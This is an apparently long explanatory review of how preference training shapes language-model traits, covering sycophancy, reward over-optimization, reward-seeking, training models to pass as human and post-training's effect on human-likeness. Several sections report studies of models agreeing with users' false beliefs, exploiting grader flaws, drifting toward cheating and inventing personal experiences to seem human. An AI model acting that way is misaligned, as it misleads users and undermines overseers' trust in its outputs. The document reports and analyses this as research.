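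The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and the direction of their bias predicted the direction of the change. This test covers only part of the theory, because the researchers had instructed the model to agree or to correct, and best-of-N selects from a model's responses without training it. They also found that a model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often than it had before that training.

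### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to correct the reward instead of trying to remove the bias from human choices. When the user's belief is false, the developer subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with it:

corrected reward = *r*(*y*) − λ × *A*(*y*)

*A*(*y*) is 1 for an agreeing reply and 0 otherwise. The right size of the penalty is

λ = β × log(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if that is negative

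where *m*₁ is the average of exp(*r*(*y*)/β) among the starting model's agreeing replies and *m*₀ the average among the correcting ones. If every agreeing reply had a reward 0.405 above every correcting one, λ would be 0.405 and would cancel the bias exactly. The researchers proved that, of all models that agree with false beliefs no more than the starting model did, the one trained with this penalty is the closest in KL to the one that ordinary RLHF would have produced. It should therefore keep as much as possible of what RLHF teaches.

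The proof guarantees only that training adds no sycophancy, so any that the starting model already had remains. Calculating λ for each prompt would also take too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty of that kind reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The researchers haven't tested in training whether their smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits than a cruder one.

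The main practical difficulty is computing *A*(*y*), because the developer needs an automatic detector of agreement, and agreement is often implicit. A reply can endorse a mistaken premise just by answering the question as asked. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to agree in ways that the detector misses.

### Over-optimization

In the casual-tone example, the reward model predicted people's preferences accurately throughout. People still preferred the casual reply in 60% of comparisons when the AI system was writing one 94% of the time. Over-optimization is a different problem, in which the reward model's score stops tracking what people want.

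A reward model is accurate only for replies like those that people have compared. Suppose annotators preferred 200-word answers to 100-word ones, and no answer in the collection was longer than 300 words. The reward model might learn that longer is better. That would do little harm at first, but training would keep lengthening replies well beyond the lengths people had compared. Selecting replies by score makes this worse, because the highest-scoring of many replies is likely to be good but also likely to be one the reward model has overrated.

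*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, was the first systematic study of the effect. Measuring it with people would have taken an enormous number of judgements, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized a language model against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the large one. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score peaked and then declined.

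For best-of-N, the large model's score followed a simple curve:

true score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a slower decline. Bigger reward models allowed more improvement before the peak. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't give a better true score at the same distance. The study is now old and its "human" was a neural network, but it established the pattern that developers watch for. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 may be a case of it outside the laboratory.

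Strong optimization can reverse the direction in which a trait changes. Shapira and colleagues point out that exp(*r*/β) gives enormous weight to a few very high scores when β is small. Suppose half of a model's replies correct the user, and all of these have a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user; 95% of these have a reward of 0, and 5% are charming enough to get a reward of 5. The average reward for agreement is 0.25, compared with 1 for correction. At β = 5, training reduces the share of replies that agree from 50% to 47%. At β = 1, where optimization is stronger, the charming replies raise that share to 75%. A developer who saw sycophancy fall under weak training would therefore be wrong to expect the same from stronger training.

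### How traits spread during training

The formula for π₁ describes where ideal training ends, but real training moves there through many small updates and may stop before reaching it. In Geodesic's blog post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the size of each update to a behaviour depends on how much better than average its reward is and how often the model already does it. If two behaviours have the same reward, the more common one gets larger updates and pulls further ahead. Under the KL-penalized solution, the ratio between them would stay the same, because both would be multiplied by the same factor.

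A habit can therefore spread even if raters are indifferent to it. If a model already uses one stock phrase more often than another that people like just as much, this kind of training can make the first phrase dominant. Chance has a similar effect. When the two behaviours started out equally common, simulated runs had different results depending on which one the model tried first, and small batches of replies made the differences larger. Geodesic also simulated a model that could do a task honestly, which worked 80% of the time, or cheat, which always worked. When cheating was rare at the start, the model first learned to do the task honestly and switched to cheating only after much longer training. The simulated models had three possible actions, and Geodesic stresses that the results don't prove that language models behave the same way.

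*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general theory of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the separate training pressures behind such a change, and reports tests of the framework in several kinds of training.

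An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes an AI system more likely to become reward-seeking, that is, to work out what the grader wants and supply it. In the post's toy model, a system can succeed at each task either through skills specific to that task or by reasoning about the grader. Practice at reasoning about the grader carries over between tasks, so with enough different tasks this reasoning can overtake the specific skills, even if the system hardly ever used it at the start. The result assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, and the post cautions against taking its details too seriously.

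If the same is true of other habits that are rewarded on many tasks, training on crowd feedback from millions of users with varied requests could favour agreeing with people and praising them. These habits might earn a little extra approval on almost any prompt, while knowing about plant diseases helps with very few.

The direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of a model from different stages of training that its grader would reward one thing while some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In a related test, they trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading, and the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33% to 86%. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the main result with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement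 learning. The Olmo 3 training rewarded answers that a program could check, so the failure to replicate is weak evidence about training on human approval.

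## Training a model to seem human on purpose

Preference training makes a model do more of whatever its raters or reward model favour, so researchers can use it to make a model seem human. DumT did the opposite, training a model to sound less human. Several groups have tried to make models seem more human since 2025, and people usually find the trained models more human than the originals. During training, these groups relied on language models or ready-made labels instead of asking a crowd who seemed human. People often mistake a machine for a person in Turing tests, which helps explain this choice.

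### Passing as human

The most careful test of whether an AI can pass as human is in Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). It is the journal version of the study in which a persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. In each game, one participant questioned two witnesses, another participant and an AI, who both tried to seem human. Participants played four games as interrogator and four as witness, which gave 1,023 usable games. An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the AI as the human half the time.

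Llama 3.1 also did better with the persona of a shy, slangy young person, winning 56% of its games with it and 38% without it. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, won 23%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 didn't do significantly better than ELIZA with either the students or the Prolific participants.

The persona didn't change the models' weights, so they could already write in a way that passed as human, but they needed guidance about which way of writing would work. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models are better at appearing human-like than at figuring out what that takes. The researchers had partly figured it out for them by choosing the persona that did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

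More time didn't help interrogators much. In a second experiment with 205 people and 15-minute conversations, they took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games and Llama 3.1 in 56%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 17 correct final verdicts, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided in 36 games played in Finnish, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to reveal the machine. Voice is harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that listen and speak, people classified about 73% of the dialogues correctly.

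Imitating a particular person is an even stricter test. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it chat with the researcher's friends and colleagues, who acted as judges. The judges picked the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed against a friend impersonating the researcher, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result differs significantly from chance.

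Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were the witness's style, such as a typo, and how the conversation flowed. This helps explain how GPT-4.5 could beat real people. Jones and Bergen argue that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, so a machine can win by matching that idea better than a real person does. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. The human witnesses had no persona to follow, and they might have done just as well if told to play the same character.

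### HAL

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, tried to make a model seem human by training it, where Jones and Bergen had used a prompt. They took transcripts of 1,116 of Jones and Bergen's games and kept the 557 in which both conversations had at least 50 words. The interrogators in those games had identified the human only 54.58% of the time, and the reasons they gave were often wrong.

The researchers therefore asked GPT-5 to judge the same pairs and to give its reasons as general statements about how the witness wrote. GPT-5 picked the human 64.81% of the time. Software sorted its 2,735 statements into 53 clusters, and a language model condensed those into 32 traits.

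GPT-5 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict from these ratings whether the witness really was human. With all 32 traits it was right 77.47% of the time, and with the 16 that had the largest weights it was right 77.12% of the time. They kept the shorter list and defined a conversation's score as

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*a*₁₆ − 2.66

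where each *a* is a rating and each *w* is the weight of that trait. These are some of the weights:

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies without over-explaining | 1.37 |
| Small typos and informal grammar | 0.71 |
| Lowercase texting style | 0.47 |
| Simple personal reasons for choices | 0.34 |
| Playful humour | −0.31 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Niche cultural references | −0.50 |
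| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

The score estimates the log-odds that the witness is human. One more point for brevity multiplies those odds by about 4, and one more point for typos doubles them. GPT-5 had proposed all 16 traits as signs of a person, but nine have negative weights. One possible reason is that many of the AI witnesses had instructions to use slang and show off their knowledge of internet culture, which would make such habits a sign of a machine in these games. Overlap between traits could also matter, because each weight measures what a trait adds after the regression accounts for the others.

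The score therefore describes how people differed from a few AI systems in a five-minute guessing game. It also worked on 146 medical conversations from another study, where a randomly chosen conversation with a human patient would score higher than one with an AI patient about 91% of the time, although the AI was the much older GPT-3.5.

To make training data, Hasan and colleagues invented 1,800 patients, each with a biography and a reason to visit a clinic. They had language models write seven conversations for each patient, 12,600 in all, and GPT-5 rated them on the 16 traits. The researchers paired conversations with the same patient, kept the 7,175 pairs whose scores differed clearly, and marked the higher-scoring conversation in each as preferred. They then used DPO to train seven open models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, on these pairs. All seven scored higher afterward,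 and larger models didn't gain consistently more than smaller ones.

In a test of one of the trained models, Qwen2.5-14B, 69 participants played a doctor, chatted with two AI patients side by side and said which seemed more human. A confident choice counted as a full win and a tentative one as three-quarters of a win. Over 326 comparisons, the HAL version had a win rate of 61.78%, the original Qwen model 53.62% and GPT-4o-mini 34.29%. These figures make the effect of the training look larger than it was, because comparisons with the weak GPT-4o-mini raised both Qwen models' win rates. The researchers' chess-style Elo ratings imply that the HAL version would win only about 55% of direct contests with the original. No human played a patient, so the test can't show whether the model would pass as a person.

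Afterwards, 55 participants described what they had looked for. Twenty-two mentioned brevity, 18 mentioned signs of AI writing such as long dashes, and 11 mentioned imperfections such as filler words. The training had rewarded much of what they noticed.

Hasan and colleagues used only tests of emotional intelligence to check whether the training made the models worse at other tasks. On one of these tests, EQBench3, the three smallest models improved and the four largest lost up to 2.4 points. They didn't test factual accuracy or the ability to follow instructions, which the training may have affected.

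Training did reduce variety in some respects. GPT-5's ratings of Qwen's conversations became more alike on brevity, follow-up questions, staying on topic and giving personal details, but more varied on slang and references to recent events. Brevity had the largest weight and changed the most, as we'd expect when training amplifies whatever is rewarded most. A model that always answers briefly could convince each doctor it talks to and still vary less than real patients.

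### Language models in the crowd's place

In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkuş (2025) had one Llama 3 model write questions and another answer each question twice, first with instructions to sound like a person and then with instructions to be formal and impersonal. They marked the first answer as preferred every time, without asking anyone to compare the two. They then used DPO to train three small open models on 10,884 such examples.

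The researchers then asked volunteers, mostly high school students who weren't native English speakers, which of two replies was more human-like. In about 2,000 votes, the volunteers chose the trained Llama and Qwen models over the originals almost 90% of the time and the trained Mistral model 79.6% of the time.

These margins are much larger than HAL's, but the task was easier. The original models often mentioned that they were language models, which immediately gave them away, while both of HAL's Qwen models were already playing a patient. The trained models also learned from answers containing invented personal experiences. In one preferred answer, the model recalls good advice from its grandmother, while the rejected answer explains that a language model has no personal experiences. The volunteers were judging which reply seemed human, and they might not have wanted an assistant that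 invents a family. The training made all three models worse at following exact instructions, by 3 to 9 points on the IFEval benchmark, with little change on most other tests.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, used reinforcement learning to build an AI companion. At first they asked leading language models whether each reply came from a human or a machine, and rewarded the companion when the answer was "human". The reward kept rising while the replies became strange. The researchers then trained their own judge on conversations written by paid annotators, labelled human, and conversations written by models, labelled machine. When a judge saw each reply without the rest of the conversation, the companion's replies sounded human but made no sense in context. To correct this, the researchers added two kinds of conversation to the judge's training data: human conversations in which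 a model had written the last reply, and others in which they had replaced the user's last message with one from a different conversation.

Half of Echo-N1's reward was for sounding human. The other half was for empathy, which a separate judge scored by comparing the companion's reply with one by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team reports large improvements over the original model, but language models also did much of the evaluation. Gemini scored some tests, and others used simulated users.

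Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) had a similar problem in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, where they used a language model as the judge. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model being trained became much worse at predicting what people had said next. Its predictions improved when the researchers trained it on the real human replies instead.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, gave the judge a real reply to compare with. Their method, Turing-RL, trains a model to write as a particular user would. The judge, another language model, sees the user's earlier messages, the user's real reply and the model's version, and gives a score *s* from 1 (the real reply is clearly the user's) to 7 (the model's version is). The reward is

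reward = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

so the model gains nothing by pushing the score above 5. The researchers added this limit because, in early experiments, models had learned to seem more human to the judge than the real users did.

Even with the limit, participants in a 360-person test chose Turing-RL's chat messages over the real user's 57% of the time, and its Reddit comments 50% of the time. A version trained only to imitate real replies, with no judge, scored 49% on chat and 41% on Reddit. If the aim is for people to be unable to tell the difference, which would mean a score of 50%, the imitation-only version did better on chat, although Turing-RL's messages were closer in content to what users had written.

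### What the crowd's verdicts would teach

In none of these projects did people's verdicts about who seemed human become the training data:

| Project | Source of the training signal | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| HAL | GPT-5's ratings, weighted by who was really human | 69 paid participants |
| Çalık and Akkuş | The instructions given to Llama 3 | Volunteers, about 2,000 votes |
| Echo-N1 | Judges trained partly on annotators' conversations | Largely language models |
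| Turing-RL | A language model comparing replies with real ones | 360 paid participants and a language model |

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 557 HAL games and found that interrogators were right 68.53% of the time when the AI had no persona and 39.85% of the time when it had one. Their overall accuracy of 54.58% combines these two very different results, though on its own it suggests that their verdicts would have taught a model very little.

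Training on verdicts like these could help at first but mislead the model later. When the machine was an ordinary chatbot, people mostly recognized the human, so a reward model trained on their choices would favour the way real people wrote. When the machine used the persona, they judged it to be the human about 60% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices would score the persona about 0.41 above the real people under the Bradley–Terry formula, almost the same gap as in the casual-tone example. Further training would move the model toward the crowd's idea of how a person writes and away from how the people in these games wrote.

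A more capable judge may not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the human in 96% of games without a persona but in only 59% of games with one. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right in 89% of all games, and the persona made little difference. The persona hid the signs that people and language models look for, but the text still differed measurably from human writing. However, GPTZero did little better than chance on ELIZA, whose text has different patterns from a modern language model's.

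HAL avoids some of this because its weights depend on which witnesses were human, regardless of what the interrogators thought. But GPT-5 chose and rated the traits, so the score can only capture differences that GPT-5 detected. Another option is to train on records of what people did instead of judgements of human-likeness. Centaur, for example, was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

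## What ordinary assistant training does to human-likeness

Developers usually train assistants to be helpful, correct and well liked, and any change in how human-like they are is a side effect. Most recent studies find that post-training makes a model's writing less human-like and the model worse at predicting what people do. An early study of GPT-3 found the opposite, and so do some recent tests of simple judgements. Few of these studies separate human feedback from the rest of post-training, so they are weak evidence about the effect of crowd feedback.

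### The GPT-3 experiments

*Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared three versions of GPT-3: the original, one tuned to follow instructions, and one trained with RLHF. The tests covered subject–verb agreement, judgements of whether sentences are acceptable, and knowledge about events. The RLHF version was the most human-like, even in its mistakes, and it tended to be uncertain where people disagreed.

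A year later, the same researchers gave figures for the agreement task in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025). The models had to continue fragments such as "The dog with the cats" with either "is" or "are". People often get these wrong because the nearest noun is plural. The original GPT-3 was right on 97% of such sentences and the RLHF version on only 28%. But the training also made the model more like people. Across nine types of sentence, the original model's accuracy was uncorrelated with people's (−0.04), while the RLHF version's was strongly correlated (0.86).

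The researchers suggest that the original model's training text contained such errors but the model seldom produced them, and that annotators may have unconsciously ranked replies with these errors more highly. Nobody has tested this explanation. The researchers call their results preliminary and say only that RLHF seems to be the main difference between the two models. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3 is several generations old and later studies have compared far more models on far more tasks.

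### Predicting what people do

Marcel Binz and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They used Psych-201, the large collection of transcripts from psychological experiments. Each transcript covers a whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw and every response. In one experiment, participants saw compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed E if the word existed or R if it didn't.

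Each model read transcripts of the experiments and, at each response, gave a probability to what the participant did next. The score for that response is the negative logarithm of the probability, so lower is better. For example, a model that gave 80% to the key the participant pressed would score 0.22, while one that gave 40% would score 0.92. The researchers averaged these scores and compared base models with their post-trained versions in three open families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3.

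The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average effect size was 0.11 for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning, and 0.07 for training to handle images. The effect size here is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small. The loss is slight, but it appeared in all three families and every area of psychology tested.

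Overconfidence may explain part of why post-trained models scored worse, but post-training also changed which choices the models expected people to make. Overconfidence alone would worsen a model's score without changing its best guesses. Suppose 70% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 70% gets an average score of 0.61, while one that gives it 95% gets 0.93, which is worse, even though both would guess A every time. But on experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models' best guesses were less accurate too. An unfamiliar prompt format doesn't explain the result, since the post-trained models did even worse with their own chat format.

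Newer assistants fall further behind their own base models at predicting people. In the Qwen family, the average effect of instruction tuning was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so a new assistant may still predict people as well as an old one, or better.

The gap was largest in reasoning tasks and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues think this is because base models learn to imitate human language, mistakes included, while training in reasoning rewards correct answers. People rely on rules of thumb and make predictable errors, so a model that has learned to avoid those errors will be worse at predicting them.

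The researchers also tried telling the models about each participant, including age, gender, education and questionnaire answers where available. This made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. A persona had doubled GPT-4.5's success rate in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, but that test only required the model to seem like some person, whereas these models had to predict what one particular person would do.

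Post-training doesn't have to reduce behavioural similarity. Centaur, a model trained on an earlier, smaller version of the collection, predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did on tasks absent from its training, with an effect size of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This gain is about twice the size of the loss from ordinary post-training, though the estimate is uncertain.

*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compares how people and models work through a task, as well as what they answer. Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and a small Qwen model were far from people on this measure, with effect sizes between 0.86 and 1.65, compared with 0.44 for Centaur. Models trained directly to match people's patterns of working came closest, at 0.22, but much of that gain disappeared on tasks with different relevant patterns.

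### What people approve of and what they do

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) argues more specifically that post-training makes a model better at predicting conduct that people endorse and worse at predicting what people actually do when the two differ. (Eilam Shapira is not the Shapira who developed the theory of sycophancy described earlier.)

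Researchers compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. The games involved bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation, and repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. For each decision, the researchers took the model's probabilities for the available answers, such as "accept" and "reject", and measured how well these correlated with people's choices.

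The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, a ratio of nearly ten to one. When both models received the same plain prompt, the ratio was still five to one. These ratios count narrow wins the same as large ones. In bargaining, the base models' median advantage in correlation was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and coordination games it was only 0.04 to 0.11. Qwen models supplied 97 of the 235 comparisons, so the result depends heavily on one family, although base models won most comparisons in every large family.

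The result reversed when there was no history of play:

| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

This makes it unlikely that post-training simply damaged the models' knowledge of people, since that would have made them worse everywhere. Eilam Shapira and colleagues point out that behaviour in repeated games depends on earlier rounds. Someone who would accept 40% of the money in the first round may turn it down in the third, after two insulting offers. People retaliate, bluff and return favours, and annotators may not approve of a model that does the same. The RLHF formula makes replies with low rewards rarer, so a model trained this way would give too little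 probability to spiteful or devious choices.

In games played once, people's choices were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The correlation was 0.62. Post-trained models' predictions also correlated more strongly with the equilibrium (0.41) than base models' predictions did (0.28), which helps explain why post-trained models predicted people's choices well in these games.

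But annotators wouldn't always approve of the equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both players betray each other at equilibrium, while a fair-minded annotator would probably favour cooperation. Post-trained models still predicted people better in games of that type, by 57 comparisons to 14, so human approval can't be the whole explanation. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart mention that post-training may also reinforce the standard solutions because these games appear so often in textbooks. Training on correct answers could do that without crowd feedback.

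The lottery result also seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training made predictions worse in every area. The participant's history may again explain the difference. The lottery test presented each choice on its own and compared the model's prediction with the share of people who chose each option, while Psych-201 includes everything one participant has done in the session.

### Writing

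Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured how closely language models' writing resembles human writing. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, news, fiction and television scripts. They gave a model the first passage and asked it to write another 500 words in the same style. They then compared the result with the second passage, using software to count 66 features of grammar and style in each.

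GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate. It also overused some words, such as "tapestry", which was 155 times as common as in the human texts and appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's passages, whatever the genre.

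OpenAI hasn't released a base version of GPT-4o, so the researchers used Llama 3 to study the effect of instruction tuning. The Llama 3 base models used most features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions had a dense, noun-heavy style like GPT-4o's. A simple statistical classifier could tell base-model text from human text about 75% of the time, and did much better with text from the instruction-tuned models. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

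Adrián Gude and colleagues looked at variety in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*. They gave models a headline and the first three words of a *New York Times* article and had them write the opening paragraph. The comparison was between base models from 2023 and instruction-tuned models from 2025. A computer grammar of English identified the constructions in each sentence, and the researchers calculated the variety of constructions with the Shannon index:

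*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of each construction and Σ means the sum over all of them. If a writer used only two constructions, equally often, *H* would be 0.69. If one of them made up 90% of the total, *H* would fall to 0.33.

Human journalists used a wider variety of constructions than any of the models, and the 2025 models used a narrower variety than the 2023 models. The difference between the 2023 and 2025 models was even larger for types of word, which the 2023 models had varied more than the journalists did. The 2025 models also wrote fewer short sentences. Between 1% and 4% of their sentences had 15 words or fewer, compared with 35–39% for the 2023 models and about a third for the journalists.

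The two generations differ in more than post-training. They include different models, and the newer ones received a longer prompt that asked for a paragraph of several sentences. The closest match is between two small Mistral models, a base version from 2023 and a later instruction-tuned one. Short sentences fell from 38% to 4% between them, so differences between developers don't fully explain the change, but these two models also received different prompts.

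Some of the lost resemblance may reflect greater honesty. The 2023 models wrote more like reporters partly because they supplied names and quotations they couldn't have known from a headline. The newer models avoided such details, and GPT-4o hardly quoted anyone. Gude and colleagues suspect that training against made-up facts caused this change. A news report without quotations is less like human journalism, but it serves readers better than one with invented quotations.

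### Why the findings differ

The findings conflict partly because researchers mean different things by "human-like". Cheng and colleagues found that chatbot replies have a more human-like tone than ordinary web text, while Reinhart and colleagues found that post-training makes grammar and vocabulary less human. A single reply can fit both findings if it opens with a friendly remark and continues in dense, noun-heavy prose. But the GPT-3 experiments and Psych-201 both concern behavioural similarity, and their results still point in opposite directions.

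Post-training might also make models more human-like on tasks where the correct answer is the one most people give. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open models on this kind of task. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two things is more like a third, such as whether a hyena or a banjo is more like a lion. The researchers used each model's answers to build a map in which similar things lie close together, then compared it with a map based on 4.7 million human judgements. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a good match, ahead of model size and the amount of training text.

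Nearly everyone would choose the hyena, so a model that gives the sensible answer also gives the human one. Base models may also do worse because they less reliably follow the instruction to reply with only the item's name. The overlap between sensible and human answers could also explain the results for games played once, where people's choices are fairly close to the textbook solution. It can't explain the GPT-3 experiments, where the RLHF version became more human-like by getting more sentences wrong.

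The age of the models is another possible explanation. The widening gap in the Qwen family suggests that recent post-training, with its emphasis on correct reasoning, moves models further from people than older methods did. But a 2023 study by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, cited by Binz and colleagues, found human-like reasoning biases in earlier language models but not in ChatGPT, which is about as old as the RLHF version of GPT-3. So even then, whether training made models more or less human-like seems to have depended on the task. Running the agreement task on current models and their base versions would show whether the GPT-3 result still holds.

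### Separating human feedback from other training

Most of these studies compare only a base model and a finished assistant. Some developers of open models publish a copy after each stage of training, so researchers can see where a change occurs. Studdiford and colleagues did this for four models. The figures are the share of the variation in the human map that each model's map explains:

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
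|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |

DPO improved the match in all four models, but the gain was tiny in the two OLMo models, and in Llama it only made up for what supervised fine-tuning had lost. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found no systematic change in Olmo 3's risky choices from either DPO or reinforcement learning, and suggests that supervised fine-tuning is the more likely source of the differences between Olmo 3's versions.

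Supervised fine-tuning also accounts for much of the loss of variety. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely a model spreads its probability over possible continuations of a story. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning reduced this breadth by 42.3% and preference training with DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. Preference training can therefore narrow a model's writing considerably, but the narrowing begins during supervised fine-tuning, and its size depends on the model.

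Even a separate figure for DPO may not measure the effect of crowd feedback. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference data for Olmo 3 include 125,000 pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the preferred reply and a much smaller one wrote the rejected reply. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. Olmo 3's DPO stage therefore tests preference training with little feedback from a human crowd.

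Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, came closer to isolating human choices. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The instruction-tuned version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the base model did, though this figure is imprecise because the base model used the word so rarely. The instruction-tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it also used 813 of them more often than the human authors did.

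They then imitated the rating stage. They made 30 pairs of abstracts, similar in content and length, with many of the overused words in one version and few in the other. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire annotators in the Global South. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the overused words. The preference was very weak but statistically significant, and the preferred wording makes a model's writing less like people's.

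Under the formula for preference training, such a preference would multiply the odds of the favoured version by only 1.1 in one round with β = 1, but by 2.6 with β = 0.1. Five rounds at the lower setting would multiply them by about 120. A preference too slight for any single annotator to notice could therefore visibly change a model's vocabulary. It is uncertain whether this happened in Llama, because the participants weren't Meta's annotators and the researchers chose pairs that differed unusually strongly in the tested words. The instruction-tuned version had also learned from example answers, which may have contained the same words.

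## What happened when companies trained on live users

A company with a popular chatbot can measure the effect of feedback by running A/B tests on people who are using the product for their own purposes. It gives a new model to a random group of users, leaves another group with the old one and compares how the two groups behave. Meta has published the fullest account of a loop built around these tests, covering 15 versions of a model for social chat. Users became more active and the model became more cheerful. However, most of the reward came from paid annotators, and staff had to intervene when training went wrong.

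### Early systems

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a promise from Tay's website: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Tay was soon denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours, according to BBC's *Tay*. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users who had exploited a vulnerability. Tay is therefore a warning about organised groups, but weak evidence about training on the reactions of millions of people who aren't trying to steer the system.

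Meta's BlenderBot 3 (2022) was a public chatbot designed to keep learning after its release. The developers of a follow-up, BlenderBot 3x, used people's feedback, including optional written criticism, to fine-tune the model and correct poor replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes BlenderBot 3x as a forerunner of the paper's own work at Meta.

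The first large experiment on engagement came from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used best-of-N selection, usually with four replies, without changing the chatbot's weights. The reward model that chose among the replies was trained on ordinary user behaviour, such as whether people kept talking or pressed a button for a different reply.

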